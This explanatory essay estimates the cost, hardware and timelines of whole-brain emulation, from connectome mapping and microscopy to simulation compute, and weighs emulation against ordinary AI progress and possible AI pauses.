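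Correcting errors in brain maps used to look like the worst obstacle. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse map would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for human checking. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a program trained to recognize what real neurons look like and reject implausible joins between fragments. Schons says it reduces the human work about 80-fold. Correcting one mouse neuron can take 40 hours, which would fall to half an hour. At that rate, a mouse's 70 million neurons would still take 17,500 working years, and 86 billion human neurons would take more than 20 million. A human map therefore requires almost complete automation, which many experts expect soon.

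The images also take up a great deal of storage. Each point in them covers a cube 10 nanometres wide, and a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ such cubes. At one byte per cube, the images would fill 500,000 terabytes. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so its images would fill 1.2 billion terabytes. Even after 100-fold compression, storing them for a year would cost nearly $3 billion at $20 per terabyte per month. The finished wiring map would need only a few thousand terabytes, but if the builders deleted the images, they could never go back for a detail they had missed.

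The Wellcome plan for the mouse brain used 20 electron microscopes for five years. At the same rate, scanning a human brain in a year would take 240,000 microscopes. Expansion microscopy might require far fewer. Technicians use an absorbent polymer to swell the tissue to about 20 times its original width, so that ordinary light microscopes can see the synapses and dyes can mark chosen molecules. If engineers combined this with the fastest light microscopes, about 16,000 machines could scan a human brain in a year, and the microscopes would cost $3 billion to $4 billion. Nobody has yet combined the two at the necessary resolution, and manufacturers make only a few hundred research microscopes of this general kind a year.

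### When a human emulation might arrive

Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's, in three to eight years for about $100 million. If that works, he suggests a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the human emulation could easily take 20 to 50 years longer, which would push it towards the end of the century. The Allen Institute in Seattle published similar dates in May 2026, but they aren't independent evidence because its article reports on the survey that Schons led.

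Schons's budget of tens of billions of dollars for a complete human emulation looks optimistic beside his other figures. Extrapolating from the mouse at present prices, he estimates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion, so his budget depends on prices falling severalfold.

His dates also assume that builders can manage without recording every neuron. In the 1980s, electrodes sampled about five cells 200 times a second. Microscopes can now record a million cells about 20 times a second, which is 20,000 times as much data. Sampling every neuron 200 times a second would take another 700-fold increase for a mouse and an 860,000-fold increase for a human. At the average pace of the past 40 years, that would take about 26 years for the mouse and 55 for the human, and progress may stop sooner because light can't reach deep into tissue. Schons instead expects modellers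 to infer much of the activity from the structure and molecules of dead tissue, an approach he calls speculative, so his date for humans is largely a guess about when somebody will learn to do that.

Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) used a different method and reached a later date. He generated 100,000 scenarios, drawing at random from ranges he thought plausible for the necessary level of detail, the hardware budget, the future price of computing, and the time needed for scanning and neuroscience. Emulation arrived in a scenario once all the requirements were met. Of the scenarios in which it arrived, 2.4% had it before 2040, a quarter before 2053, and half before 2064. In 20% of all scenarios, computers never became powerful enough, and including those would move the median to between 2064 and 2080.

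Sandberg warns that the results mostly combine his own guesses. One of these, a $1 billion cap on the hardware budget, now looks outdated, and it is part of the reason computing power was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of his scenarios. Zanichelli and colleagues now consider experimental data the main barrier, ahead of both hardware and algorithms. If they are right, the scenarios in which neuroscience comes last deserve more weight. Sandberg notes that in those scenarios a breakthrough could come suddenly, after a long period in which most people thought the field was making no progress.

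### The hardware for one emulation

A rough calculation of the computing needed to run a human emulation at natural speed starts with 86 billion neurons, each with five compartments and working ion channels, and 170 trillion synapses whose strength changes temporarily with use. The program updates the whole model 10,000 times a second.

- A neuron takes about 3.45 million operations a second, so all of them take 3.0 × 10¹⁷.
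- A synapse takes about 8 operations per update, or 80,000 a second, so all of them take 1.36 × 10¹⁹.

The emulation would need a total of about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Nvidia's H100 AI chip can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations of this kind a second, so the computation would take about 209,000 H100s at perfect efficiency. Moving the data would take even more, about nine million, because reading 16 bytes for every synapse at every update means reading 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes a second.

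Most of this work is unnecessary, because a typical neuron fires only about once a second. The program could update each synapse only when a spike arrives, using about 100 operations to work out what has changed since the last one. The synapses would then take about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and several thousand chips could do all the computing.

Memory then becomes the limit, because the state of every synapse has to stay available even when the synapse is inactive. The first calculation left out long-term plasticity, which roughly doubles the storage to 32 bytes per synapse, or 5.4 petabytes in total. Storing some of the numbers less precisely might reduce this to 3.5 petabytes. At that size, the emulation would need roughly 40,000 H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Dropping the weakest synapses might cut the memory to one or two petabytes and the number of chips to between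 10,000 and 20,000. At $2 per chip per hour, the emulation would cost between $20,000 and $80,000 an hour.

Nobody has tested the last saving, leaving out the weakest synapses, on a detailed brain model. It is also better suited to building general intelligence than to preserving Anna, because a generic brain might work well without those synapses, but some of Anna's might hold her fainter memories.

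Simpler neurons would not reduce the number of chips much, because synapses fill most of the memory either way. Schons estimates that even with the simplest neurons, a human brain would need about 20,000 graphics processors, compared with 20 for a mouse. Simpler neurons would mainly make the emulation faster. On 20,000 chips, computing one update of the five-compartment neurons takes about 11 microseconds and covers 100 microseconds of brain time. The emulation could therefore run at most about nine times faster than a person, or perhaps five times faster after allowing for the time chips take to exchange signals. Point neurons need about a hundredth of the computing, so communication between chips would limit their speed. Modeling synapses in more detail, perhaps by tracking their proteins, would add about 34,000 chips for every extra 16 bytes per synapse.

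Fudan University's human-scale simulation ran slowly mainly because its processors spent much of their time waiting for signals from one another. Still, AI companies already run data centres with enough chips for one emulation, so a builder with enough money could get the hardware today, but not the data to load into it.

### What AI does without a brain scan

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates the difficulty of its test tasks by how long people took to do them. On its original set, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities useful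 for AI research are still growing fast and getting harder to measure. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

AI also helps with AI research. Newsroom America mentions another METR study, from November, which found that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

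AI models are weaker where success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models were tried on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Fast progress on checkable tasks therefore doesn't show how soon models will do as well on tasks that need judgement.

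A faithful human emulation would have ordinary human judgement from the start, so it would still be useful if AI's judgement stayed weak for decades. But nobody needs emulation for the abilities AI already has, since developers achieved them without copying a brain. That doesn't show that emulation would fail. Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers, and the success of aeroplanes is no evidence that a mechanical bird is impossible.

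The slow progress on emulating the worm is equally poor evidence about how soon human-level AI will arrive. Nobody can yet emulate this animal, which has only 300 neurons, but the difficulty has little to do with intelligence or computing power. A single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons. Collecting the data is harder. A crawling worm swings its head nearly twice the head's own width every second, and no current algorithm can track its body through all its twists, so recordings of freely moving worms reach less than a third of their neurons. AI developers have had much easier access to data, because people had already put enormous amounts of text and code into digital form.

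### How much AI could speed up emulation

PATHFINDER shows that AI can remove a major obstacle to emulation. More capable systems might also choose better experiments, design instruments and find ways to simulate a synapse with less computation. Schons doubts that such gains would multiply across the project, because it has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. If emulation is 20 years away and half of that time is physical work, an AI that made everything else instantaneous would still leave ten years.

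Money can shorten some of the physical work, since twice as many microscopes can scan a brain in half the time. Other steps are harder to shorten this way. With expansion microscopy, each cubic millimetre of tissue takes four or five days to prepare and image, and a human brain contains about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Technicians can process many at once, but preparing even one batch takes days, and the whole brain would probably take several weeks with any number of machines.

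Working out the rules of learning could take longer. One approach is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, then preserve them chemically and examine their molecules. The neurons need one to three months to mature, and each yields only one measurement because the examination destroys it. A million measurements might cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements modellers would need.

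The builders would also have to practise on mice, because a human scan destroys the brain. If they later discovered that an unlabelled molecule mattered, they could not return to that brain to measure it. To check that an emulated mouse still learns normally after three months, they would have to keep living mice for three months as a comparison, however capable the AI is.

If very capable AI existed tomorrow and its owners spent about $10 billion on microscopes and laboratories, a human emulation might take six months in the best case, with nearly everything working the first time. More than a year seems more likely, and it could take much longer because the number of measurements needed is unknown. Emulation would then come after AGI and largely because of it. Schons's central date for emulation would come before AGI only if AGI were more than 20 years away.

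### Reasons to build emulations anyway

Andregg hopes that uploading will let people keep up with AI instead of watching a few companies build systems that nobody else understands. He points out that transistors are a billion times faster than neurons, but an emulation on the chips considered above would run only about five times as fast as a brain, because a computer has to carry out an enormous number of operations for each moment of brain activity.

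The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips per copy. The emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour. At five times human speed, that is $8,000 per hour of thought, compared with perhaps $200 for a senior professional. Cheaper chips would make both emulation and AI cheaper to run, so they wouldn't close the gap between the two.

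Andregg's stronger point is that an emulation would start with a person's values and moral intuitions, whereas AI developers have to train values into their systems and may fail. That could justify spending a lot on a few emulations in positions of trust. But he also wants emulations to be editable, and altering one enough for it to keep up with much more capable AI might change the values that made it trustworthy.

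Emulations would have a better chance of mattering if governments agreed to pause advanced AI until emulations were ready. Funding research now could then help by shortening the wait. Suppose emulations take T months to build after the pause begins, the pause has the same chance h of collapsing each month, and earlier research saves Δ months. The chance that the saving makes the difference is roughly

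hΔe^(−hT)

The chance that the time saved, Δ, lets emulations arrive before the pause collapses is largest when the rate of collapse, h, is 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). If T is 12 months and a $100 million investment saves 0.3 months, that chance is at most about 0.9%, even if the pause happens. The 0.3 months is a guess, but a small saving matters little because a stable pause would last until emulations are ready anyway, and a fragile one would probably collapse long before then.

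Zanichelli and colleagues' argument for more funding doesn't depend on emulation arriving before artificial general intelligence. They estimate that the world has spent only about $0.5 billion a year on basic neuroscience over the past 20 years, and that everyone working specifically on emulation could fit in one workshop room. They think that for low hundreds of millions of dollars, a project could attempt a faithful emulation of an insect or a small fish and find out which biological details matter. Such a project would be useful to medicine and to neuroscience in general, and it would replace much of the guesswork behind estimated dates for human emulation with measurements. A mouse project would cost $1 billion or more. A human project would cost $10 billion or more, and they would wait about a decade or longer before attempting it.

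Schons became interested in emulation mainly because he hoped it could reduce the risks of advanced AI. He has become less sure of that as AI progress has sped up, and now gives more weight to emulation's scientific uses. People who hope to survive through emulation have less reason to worry about which technology comes first. If chemical fixation can preserve what makes Anna who she is, her brain could stay in storage for decades until emulation is possible, and an AGI built before then might bring emulation sooner.
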